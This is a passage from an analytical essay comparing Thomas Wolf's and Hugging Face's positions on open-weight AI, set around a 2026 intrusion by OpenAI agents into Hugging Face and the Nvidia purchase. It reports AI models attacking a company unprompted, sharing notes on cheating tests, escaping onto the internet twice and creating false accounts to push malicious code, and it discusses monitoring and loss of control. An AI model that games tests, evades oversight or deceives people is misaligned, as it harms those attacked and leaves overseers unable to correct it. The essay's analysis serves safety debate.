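He gave NPR a longer account the following week, in UALR Public Radio's *AI executive calls OpenAI hacking event a wake-up call for the industry*. When the interviewer remarked that he did not seem very worried, he described his attitude as "an informed level of concern". He said that OpenAI had probably not monitored its system enough, and that developers needed to get better at detecting and understanding what frontier models were doing. He did not think this required any new invention. He feared that without more transparency and wider access to models for defence, power would end up with a couple of companies that answer to nobody. He again praised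 OpenAI for explaining what had happened, and hoped other companies would do the same without fear for their reputations.

### Would vetted access have been enough?

The intrusion is good evidence that defenders sometimes need an open model. Hugging Face had urgent work that commercial services blocked, and it completed the work with a model it could run itself. Wolf's wider conclusion, that defenders must have open access because vetted access is too slow, is less certain. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its vetted-access programme after the attack, but could have done so before, since a company that runs the Hub was an obvious target for attackers and a clear candidate for the programme.

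Platformer reports that the Trump administration had made limits on cyber capabilities a condition of releasing US models, so the guardrails were not entirely the companies' own choice. A government that imposed such limits could also require a fast exception for companies under attack.

Vetted access would still have left some problems. A small business is unlikely to apply to several AI companies in case somebody attacks it. An approved user also has to send its logs, which may contain working passwords, to an outside company, whereas Hugging Face kept everything on its own machines. So open models would probably remain useful to defenders even if every laboratory ran a quick and generous access programme.

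It is less clear that defenders need open models close to the frontier. Open models were months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity, but GLM-5.2 only had to interpret the record of an attack, which is easier than carrying one out. A defender who must repair unknown flaws as quickly as an attacker finds them would need a stronger model, but this case didn't involve that task. Governments could delay the release of much more capable open models without taking away the one Hugging Face used.

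Wolf also told NPR that events had been "the exact opposite of what people were thinking", because a closed system attacked his company and an open one helped defend it. This does little to answer the objections to open release. OpenAI's models did the damage while their safeguards were reduced, and anyone who has a model's weights can reduce its safeguards. If open models stay six to seven months behind closed ones, one could match the hacking ability of GPT-5.6, which was new in June 2026, around the beginning of 2027. People could then run such attacks on purpose, and no company could shut the model down as OpenAI did with its prototype.

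To know whether open release helps defenders more than attackers, researchers would have to compare the attacks that open models enable with those they help stop, including attacks by people who are never caught. The July intrusion is only one case of open release helping defenders, and Amodei does not have the full comparison either. His doubts about the industry's claim are a reason to test models, but they do not show that attackers would benefit more.

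### Monitoring, prevention and alignment

Wolf's confidence about monitoring conflicts with what Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wrote about the same incident. Wolf told NPR, "I know the remediation tools for this are here". Toner (2026) wrote that AI developers had long expected something like this and that the world's best scientists and engineers "still don't know how to prevent it".

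Both can be right, because monitoring and prevention are different tasks. Developers monitor a model to notice bad behaviour in time to stop it. To prevent the behaviour, they have to train a model that doesn't attempt it, even when breaking the rules would help it complete its task.

Later findings support Wolf's view that OpenAI watched its models too little. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that during May and June a group of models used an internal message board to exchange notes about cheating in tests, and that staff did not notice for weeks. Staff cleaned up the affected system after they eventually found that the models had got out onto the internet. Two days later the models got out again, and this time nobody noticed. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI learned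 of the attack on Hugging Face only after the FBI did. OpenAI says its own security team discovered the activity.

OpenAI could have read its agents' messages without a scientific breakthrough. It also had reason to expect trouble. *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (Barry, 2026) showed that expert assessments and cybersecurity tests had already suggested that frontier models could carry out such an attack. Yet OpenAI, a rich laboratory that had just dealt with one escape, missed the next. Wolf's point that the tools exist therefore offers little reassurance about how companies will use them.

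Monitoring also depends on who runs the model. OpenAI could have monitored its agents because they ran on its computers, and a company that rents out an open model could monitor its customers too. Nobody could monitor a copy on an attacker's own machine. Better monitoring would make closed laboratories safer, but it doesn't answer the objection that open-weight developers can't see how people use their models.

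By September Wolf had become more worried about the models themselves. In a Financial Times article of 10 September, he described three layers of defence: isolated test environments, guardrails that monitor what a model does, and alignment training that should make it refuse harmful actions. 鲍's Chinese account of the article, *被OpenAI的AI攻破之后，Hugging Face创始人刊文*, says Wolf argued that the third layer could not hold once the first two had failed, and that unless developers repaired it, they would only be building walls around a rotten core. He was more troubled by another case, in which Anthropic's Mythos model created several false accounts to persuade a programmer to accept malicious code. In all these incidents, he noted, the models never treated deception or intrusion as unacceptable.

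This is much closer to Toner's position than Wolf's NPR interview was. It is also the closest he comes in these statements to discussing loss of control, the fear that people will be unable to stop or correct an advanced AI system. He proposed that developers share their safety and alignment research so they can learn from each other's mistakes, and that they build open-weight models for defence and distribute them widely before the next attack. He also announced an Open Alignment team at Hugging Face and called for a hundredfold increase in transparency and research.

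Sharing alignment research does not require a developer to publish its most capable model. OpenAI could release its training methods, its failures and the full logs of the July incident without releasing the weights of GPT-5.6 Sol. Outside researchers need weights for some work, such as studying what happens inside a model when it deceives someone, but they can do much of it on weaker models. Wolf's case for open safety research is therefore stronger than his safety case for releasing frontier weights, and Amodei could support the first while doubting the second.

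### Biological misuse and irreversible release

Wolf's July post, the NPR interview and 鲍's account of the Financial Times article contain no reply to the objection about biological weapons or to the problem that a developer cannot withdraw weights after finding a danger. When the NPR interviewer raised the fear that malicious people would use open models, Wolf acknowledged that such models are "slightly easier to access", then talked about the closed system that had attacked his company.

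Wolf made a more general argument in his 2025 reply to Amodei, where he called open-source technology "likely our most important asset" for a safe transition to a society that uses AI everywhere. His argument was about resilience, but having a working copy of a model does not protect an institution from someone who uses another copy to make a pathogen.

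## How Wolf's view compares with Hugging Face's official position

Wolf often writes "we" when he describes Hugging Face's work, so he partly speaks for the company in his posts. The company also states its positions more formally when it answers government consultations, reports on its own security incidents and signs open letters. Clément Delangue, the chief executive, speaks for it in interviews. Its policy and ethics researchers publish papers under their own names, and some also write the consultation replies. Hugging Face lists more than 30 submissions, testimonies and guides for policymakers in the United States, the European Union and Britain since June 2022.

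All of these sources favour open release. But Hugging Face accepts more limits on it than Wolf usually mentions, and relies far more on the argument that openness would help the United States compete with China.

### What Hugging Face has asked governments to do

In early 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, asked for views on powerful models whose weights anyone can download. Hugging Face (2024) replied that a definition of "open" should cover at least a model's datasets, its weights, and how its developer trained and deployed it. This is close to Wolf's ideal of full publication. On regulation, the company recommended starting with voluntary reports in which developers list the repeatable tests they have run. It opposed relying on a single cut-off, such as the amount of training computation, to decide which models need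 government attention, but it wanted strong transparency requirements for all commercial products, open or closed.

Hugging Face also compared open weights with models that people can use only through a hosted service. It argued that open weights can be the riskier option when three conditions hold:

- The attacker needs a kind of fine-tuning that the hosted service doesn't offer.
- Software can easily recognise the malicious output, so the service's filters would have caught it.
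- The service's safeguards withstand simple tricks.

This is a form of marginal-risk reasoning, and it is more specific than anything Wolf told NPR when the interviewer asked about malicious users. But it is awkward for Hugging Face, because every improvement in closed services' safeguards makes open weights look worse by comparison. The three conditions also leave out a provider's power to close an abuser's account, which Hugging Face discussed elsewhere in the same reply.

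The company did address dangers discovered after a model's release. A site such as the Hub can attach a warning to the model, restrict who may download it or remove it. These steps make the model much harder to find, though Hugging Face acknowledged that people also share weights through file-sharing networks. It said that existing controls on information should apply to high-risk subjects. It wrote this more than two years before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, when it could still argue that using AI for an attack often cost more than using people.

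The next year the White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan. Hugging Face (2025) wanted the government to expand the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing time and data, and to reserve part of all publicly funded computing for open-source projects. It warned that publishers were selling their archives to closed developers for hundreds of millions of dollars, which could leave small open developers without good data. It therefore asked for tax incentives for organisations that contribute to public data collections. Its other requests concerned smaller, more efficient models and better documentation for security. In its summary of the submission, *AI Policy @🤗: Response to the White House AI Action Plan RFI* (2025), Hugging Face matched degrees of openness to security needs. A fully open model allows the most extensive safety certification, while an organisation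 with secrets to protect may need only weights it can run on computers cut off from the internet.

Hugging Face made its most concrete request in March 2026, when the Department of Energy was planning to train 100,000 scientists and engineers in AI under its Genesis Mission. The company proposed that every project the department funds publish its datasets, code and tests by default (Hugging Face, 2026). Projects could delay or restrict a release for security or intellectual property reasons. The company also wanted the department to award grants partly on whether other groups reuse what a project publishes. It cited its own analysis of more than 850,000 models, in which disclosure of training data fell from nearly 80 percent in 2022 to 39 percent in 2025. It blamed the decline on incentives.

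This proposal addresses the biggest weakness in Wolf's scientific argument, which is that most developers of open models don't publish what an outsider would need to reproduce the models. Wolf mostly relies on example and persuasion to change this, while a funding agency can refuse to pay developers who don't publish. But the rule would cover only publicly funded work, so it wouldn't oblige Alibaba or Amazon to publish anything.

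### The July letter and the incident report

Hugging Face signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the letter of 24 July 2026 against restrictions on open models. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), Microsoft organised the letter. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, including the chip makers Nvidia, AMD and Intel, cloud companies, investors such as Andreessen Horowitz, and non-profits such as Mozilla and EleutherAI.

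The signatories argued that open weights let organisations use advanced models without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task, increase competition, and protect customers from lock-in to one supplier. They also warned that a few closed models create "single points of failure", which is almost the same as Wolf's resilience argument. They conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of the weights after release and altered versions are hard to trace. But they argued that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparable models, and that outside researchers can find and repair faults in models they can inspect.

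The letter asks governments for computing power for start-ups and researchers, shared datasets and tests, and no "premature restrictions" on open models. It also defends distillation, which Willison found surprising, and calls for targeted legal action against unlawful copying of closed models rather than broad limits on the technique. Hugging Face had a practical reason to agree, since its Open-R1 project began by training small models on solutions generated by DeepSeek's R1.

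The letter doesn't commit its signatories to publishing weights, let alone data and recipes, so OpenAI and Google could sign it and keep their best models closed. Hugging Face's own submissions are much closer to Wolf's idea of open science.

Hugging Face was more cautious than Wolf in its report on the July intrusion. It said the guardrails on commercial models had blocked its investigators, but added, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an attack happens. Wolf concluded more broadly from the same experience that defenders need wide access to near-frontier tools within hours or minutes. Companies can follow the official advice with existing open models, but meeting the need Wolf describes requires somebody to keep releasing ones close to the frontier.

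### Delangue on guardrails and China

Delangue was blunter than the report. "We defended ourselves with an open model", he told CBS (quoted in Stan, 2026, *American models broke into Hugging Face*). He said that guardrails had ruled out using an API, which lets customers' software use a hosted model. That was true of the services the investigators tried, but it is too strong as a general claim, because a provider could have exempted the investigators from its guardrails.

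Delangue and Wolf agree on concentration of power. In July 2026, Delangue argued that the AI industry's future depends on competition rather than consolidation (Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026, *Hugging Face's CEO on Open Source AI, Model Routing*).

They differ more over China. In August Delangue told CNBC that Chinese developers were "clearly dominating on open models right now", and that he wouldn't be surprised if they started to dominate at the frontier by the end of 2026 or in 2027. He based the first claim partly on the Chinese share of downloads from the Hub, which shows what people use rather than what the best models can do. He attributed China's success to its laboratories building on one another's published work, while the big American ones are "building in silos". In early December the best Chinese open model was still about three months behind the leading closed models on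 Raschka's figures, so a Chinese lead by the end of 2026 looks unlikely.

Wolf objected in 2025 when Amodei treated AI as a race between two nations, arguing that anyone in the world could download DeepSeek's model. Hugging Face, however, uses that race to argue for openness in its submissions to the US government. The company told the White House that the United States "must lead in open-source AI", and the Department of Energy that open science could put the country ahead of China.

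These two arguments are hard to reconcile, because Chinese laboratories can use whatever an American one publishes. Openness could still help the United States in other ways. American companies would adopt AI more cheaply, and developers elsewhere might build on American models instead of Chinese ones. But openness would also speed up research in both countries, so it can't give the United States much of a lead in capability. Wolf's version is more consistent, since he values open models for what they offer people everywhere. Hugging Face wrote its submissions for American officials, who have more reason to care about national advantage, which probably explains some of the difference.

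### Degrees of release and the Hub's rules

Irene Solaiman, the company's chief policy officer, signed both the 2025 and the 2026 submissions. Her 2023 paper *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, which the company cited in its 2024 reply, places releases on a scale from fully closed to fully open. Staged releases, hosted applications, APIs and downloadable weights fall in between.

In its 2024 reply, Hugging Face also distinguishes between how many people can use a model and how varied they are. A free chatbot may reach millions of people, none of whom can study its weights. A gated download, for which people have to apply, reaches far fewer, but they can include the independent researchers best placed to find the model's faults. Hugging Face also points out that weights are of little use to people without the computers or skills to run them. After the July intrusion, Wolf called for quick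 and wide access, which leaves less room for gating because a company under attack doesn't have time to go through an application process.

Staff researchers have also said that developers should not build some kinds of AI at all. Avijit Ghosh, another signatory of the submissions, wrote *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) with his colleagues Margaret Mitchell, Sasha Luccioni and Giada Pistilli. They argued that the risks to people grow as users hand more control to an agent. This objection applies equally to open and closed models. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, the sort of behaviour the paper warned about. In his July interviews, Wolf talked mainly about monitoring such systems better.

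The Hub puts some of these ideas into practice. Developers can require people to apply for access before downloading a model, and Hugging Face requires documentation for anything with more than 10,000 downloads. The company forbids models built for deliberate harm, sexual content about people who haven't consented, and any sexual content involving minors. It has restricted GPT-4chan, which tended to produce harassing text, and models that copy a real person's voice or likeness without permission.

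Enforcement is weak, as the thousands of "uncensored" models on the site suggest. The clearest evidence concerns Spaces, applications that people use on the Hub through a browser. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) reports that seven of nine highly ranked image-editing Spaces complied when given a picture of a clothed woman and a six-word request to undress her. Of nearly 500 Spaces the group examined, only 3 percent showed signs of checking the images they produced, and none checked users' requests. The group then set up its own image-editing Spaces, without advertising them for sexual content, to see what people would ask for. Of the requests, 73 percent were sexual, and nearly 7 percent of those involved a minor. Senator Margaret Hassan put these findings to Delangue in a letter of 30 July and asked what the company would do about them (Joint Economic Committee, 2026).

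These results are especially damaging because Hugging Face had told the US government in 2024 that nonconsensual sexual images were the most serious and pressing risk of new models. It also can't say that the weights are beyond its reach, because it can switch off a Space on its own site. According to Hassan's letter, the company reportedly said that it wouldn't be technically possible to filter every request or scan every output across the platform. In August AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce nonconsensual sexual images. The company could still be right, since testing each application is much easier than checking everything people do with it, but the prototype suggests that Hugging Face could have enforced its rules far better than it did.

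The main differences between Wolf and the company are as follows.

| Subject | Wolf | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Data and recipes | Shares them for Hugging Face's own models, but also welcomes weights alone from others | Includes them in its definition of openness and wants publicly funded projects to publish by default |
| Concentration of power | A few suppliers could cut users off; copies of open models protect them | Open weights reduce lock-in and single points of failure; Delangue prefers competition to consolidation |
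| National competition | Objects to treating AI as a race between two countries | Presents openness as a way for the United States to lead; Delangue warns that China is ahead in open models |
| Regulation | Asks developers for more transparency and shared safety research | Prefers voluntary reporting at first and opposes a single computing threshold and early limits on open models |
| Limits on release | Wants defenders to get near-frontier models within hours | Supports gated access, removal of models built for harm and exceptions for risky research |

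### The commercial interest and the Nvidia purchase

Hugging Face makes its money from a site that hosts open models, so its policy positions usually suit its business. The 2026 submission is an obvious example. The company urged the Department of Energy to pay for a national repository of scientific models and data, a contract it might have won itself, and named the Hub as a working example of such a repository.

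Such a motive is a reason to check what Hugging Face leaves out. The caveat in its incident report counts in the company's favour, because the incident was excellent publicity for open models and the company still warned readers against drawing too much from it.

The commercial stakes rose on 3 September 2026, when Nvidia agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion. 方 (2026) reported in *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* that shareholders would receive $11.9 billion and that up to $1 billion more would go towards keeping staff. As a co-founder, Wolf presumably stands to gain a great deal. The price is nearly three times the company's 2023 valuation and about 86 times its annual revenue of $150 million, according to *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia must therefore expect either very fast growth or benefits to its other businesses, above all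 chip sales.

Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), promised in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the site would stay open to models from every developer, keep supporting other companies' chips and cloud services, and not require anyone to use Nvidia's hardware. He added that Delangue had approached him about the sale. Only about six weeks earlier, Delangue had publicly argued for competition over consolidation.

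Nvidia has some reason to keep these promises. Stanciuc notes that neutrality is a large part of why 18 million developers and 200,000 companies use the site, and they could leave if it began to favour one supplier. But Nvidia could favour its own products without breaking its promises. If engineers made each new model run well on Nvidia's chips three months before AMD's, everyone would still be free to choose AMD, but fewer people would want to. Nvidia is also the largest contributor of open models and data to the Hub, with more than 500 models, so it would control a site where its models compete with everyone else's.

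The US Justice Department is looking at the same problem. Reuters reported that officials have asked whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). A broader investigation of Nvidia, which began under President Biden, is also under way. As of 29 October, the department had not publicly challenged the purchase or announced a second request, the formal demand for documents that opens a full merger review. Nvidia expected to complete the deal in the first half of 2027.

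The purchase is hard to reconcile with the argument Wolf made in January 2025, when he asked readers to imagine an internet that ran entirely through one company's data centres. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, would own the main place where people find open models. By Wolf's reasoning, an independent site with copies of the most important models would protect users better than a promise from Nvidia.
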